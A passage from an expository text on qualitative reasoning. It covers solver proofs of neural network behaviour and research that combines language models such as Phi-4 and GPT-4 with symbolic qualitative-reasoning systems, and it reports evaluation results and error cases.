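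For pressure drops of 2 or more, A − P − 1.9 is at most −0.9, so that hidden unit is always off. This proves that the slope is zero or positive for all of these infinitely many inputs.

The amount of computation depends on how many combinations of units the solver has to consider. Two units have four combinations, ten have about a thousand and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. The solver calculates bounds, such as the −0.9 above, that eliminate every combination in which a particular unit is on, so it does not have to list them all. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. Dividing the region into smaller parts tightens the bounds but gives the solver more parts to check.

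A qualitative model specifies what to prove. For the valve, the solver would have to show that the effect of the opening is positive at pressure drops above some small value, negative at pressure drops below the negative of that value, and within a tolerance of zero when the pressure drop is zero. The gap around zero is necessary because the effect a network learns is unlikely to change sign at exactly zero pressure drop.

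Such a proof covers the network's responses to every input in a region, including those that finite testing misses. It does not cover the network's internal states, and its value depends on whether the qualitative model is correct. If that model came from the confounded plant records, its sign would be wrong, and the solver would prove that the network matches it.

### Language models that write the qualitative model

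Writing qualitative models by hand is slow, which has limited their use since the 1980s. Language models can read almost any description of a situation, so several researchers have tried using them to produce the qualitative model while a conventional program does the reasoning.

In 2025 Forbus tried this with questions from QuaRel, the set of story questions that compare two situations. One question describes a snowboarder named Mike who goes much faster after reaching a patch of ice, and asks whether snow or ice is smoother. The planned system works in four steps:

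1. A language model restates the story as two short, comparable events, "Mike snowboarding on snow" and "Mike snowboarding on ice".
2. The language model names the quantity in the question (smoothness) and another quantity that differs between the events (friction, which is lower on ice).
3. CNLU, a symbolic language program with a hand-built grammar and knowledge base, turns the events into a qualitative model. The knowledge base states that speed falls as friction rises and that friction falls as the surface gets smoother.
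4. A reasoning program carries the difference through these relations, by the method of differential qualitative analysis. Less friction goes with a smoother surface, so the answer is ice.

The story mentions speed but not friction, so the language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, did part of the physical reasoning itself when it named friction as the difference. The last step also goes from effect (friction) to cause (smoothness). Forbus notes that this form of analysis works equally well in either direction, so a correct answer is not evidence that any part of the system represents which quantity is the cause.

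Small changes to the prompt changed Phi-4's restatement. In one case, it described the second event as Mike hitting a piece of ice, which could mean a collision.

Another of Forbus's examples shows how a wrong restatement can lead to the right answer. John and Rita go for a run, Rita gets tired and rests on a bench, and the question is who has run farther after twenty minutes. Phi-4 assumed that Rita stayed on the bench for the rest of the time, which the story does not state. With some prompts, the restatement had Rita resting for all twenty minutes, which contradicts the story. The language model Olmo 2 reduced the events to "John runs" and "Rita rests". All of these versions imply the expected answer, that John ran farther.

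Questions with two possible answers often fail to expose such mistakes, so Forbus suggests examining the model that the system builds. A structure-matching program could compare that model with a correct one. One could also choose questions for which correct and incorrect models give different answers. Suppose John runs 100 metres a minute for twenty minutes, while Rita runs 300 metres a minute for ten and then rests. If asked who ran farther, a system that has recorded only "Rita rests" would still choose John, although Rita ran 3,000 metres and John ran 2,000.

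Forbus tried the steps on individual examples and reported no overall accuracy. In an October 2025 study, Lian and Forbus measured how well a similar combination extracts qualitative relations from text. They used the general sentences that accompany the questions in QuaRTz, such as one stating that temperature is lower when particles move more slowly. The systems had to list the quantities in each sentence and the direction in which each changes, which in this example are "speed, minus" and "temperature, minus", but did not have to answer the questions.

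Phi-4 restated sentences in a fixed form that CNLU could read more easily, and it helped add 28 entries to CNLU's dictionary. The table gives the results on 81 sentences. Scores are out of 100, with half credit for a quantity that nearly matches the expected one.

| System | Quantities found | Correct signs, among quantities found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLU alone | 16.05 | 90.00 | 11.78 |
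| CNLU with new dictionary entries | 22.33 | 91.05 | 17.44 |
| CNLU with restated sentences | 26.60 | 94.44 | 22.62 |
| CNLU with both | 34.67 | 90.76 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 95.21 | 87.88 |

The combination did much better than CNLU alone and much worse than Phi-4 alone. Almost all of the difference came from how well each system found the quantities. The sign scores are similar but cover different sentences, because each system receives a sign score only for quantities it found, and CNLU may have found mainly the easy ones.

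Phi-4 sometimes made a sentence worse by restating it. For example, CNLU could already read "More people need more resources", but Phi-4 turned it into a clumsy comparison between people who are "more in number" and people. Phi-4 also made mistakes when used alone, such as leaving out a sign or merging three quantities into one. Lian and Forbus add that Phi-4's training data may have included QuaRTz.

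At least one item in the answer key is debatable. The key gives the Earth's age as the cause for a sentence stating that convection on the early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster. Phi-4 answered "convection" and received no credit, although the sentence presents faster convection as the reason.

Shinpei Suzuki and Masaharu Yoshioka, in the proceedings edited by Wolter and Falomir, ran a full simulation, but for only one problem. In it, someone stretches a spring attached to a wall and releases it on a rough floor. GPT-4 listed the objects, the processes (motion along a surface, spring motion and friction) and the starting signs of the quantities. A database supplied the physical laws for each process, and a simulator based on Forbus's qualitative process theory generated the possible states.

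The resulting graph has a starting state and 14 others. It includes a cycle in which the spring moves back and forth, and states in which friction has brought it to rest while stretched, compressed or at its natural length. As in de Kleer and Bobrow's description of a spring with friction, the cycle does not show the swings getting smaller.

Suzuki and Yoshioka did part of the work by hand, extracting the information from GPT-4's answers and rewording its descriptions of the laws to match the database. They also asked GPT-4 which force is the reaction to static friction. It named the pull of the spring and cited Newton's third law. That explanation is wrong because the third law relates forces on different objects, while the spring's pull and the friction act on the same one. These forces are equal only while the spring is at rest. The simulator used this balance only for the resting states,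 so the mistake did not make the graph wrong.

### What the score of a combined system measures

When a combined system answers correctly, its symbolic part has reasoned correctly from the model it received, but the language model might have supplied only a list of objects and processes. In Suzuki and Yoshioka's system, for example, the database contains the relation between a spring's length and its force, so the simulation would be the same even if GPT-4 could not work out the motion itself. The John and Rita example shows that even the list may be wrong.

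A poor score can be equally misleading. Lian and Forbus's best combination scored 30.90 on sentences where its language model alone scored 87.88. Most of the failures came from CNLU's limited grammar and dictionary, so someone who saw only the lower score could wrongly conclude that the language model could not recognise causal relations.

Scoring the written model separately avoids both mistakes. Teachers already use a similar method with students. Nihal Fawzi and colleagues, in the same 2024 proceedings, built a reference model of how the body regulates melatonin. Software compares it with the qualitative models that secondary-school students build and uses the differences to generate guidance. Such a comparison could show whether a language model had left out a process, reversed a sign or misplaced a landmark.

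A language model may write a correct qualitative model without using it to make predictions. We could check this by asking it to write the sign equation for a valve, and then asking it in a new session, without the equation, what happens when someone opens a valve between equal pressures. If it writes that the effect of the opening has the sign of the pressure drop, its equation predicts no change in flow, so an answer that the flow will increase does not follow from it. If the answer and the equation agree, the language model might still have recalled both from a textbook, so the check needs unfamiliar devices or invented laws. We could also use the written equation to choose which quantity to look for inside the network, and as the simpler model in a test of causal abstraction.
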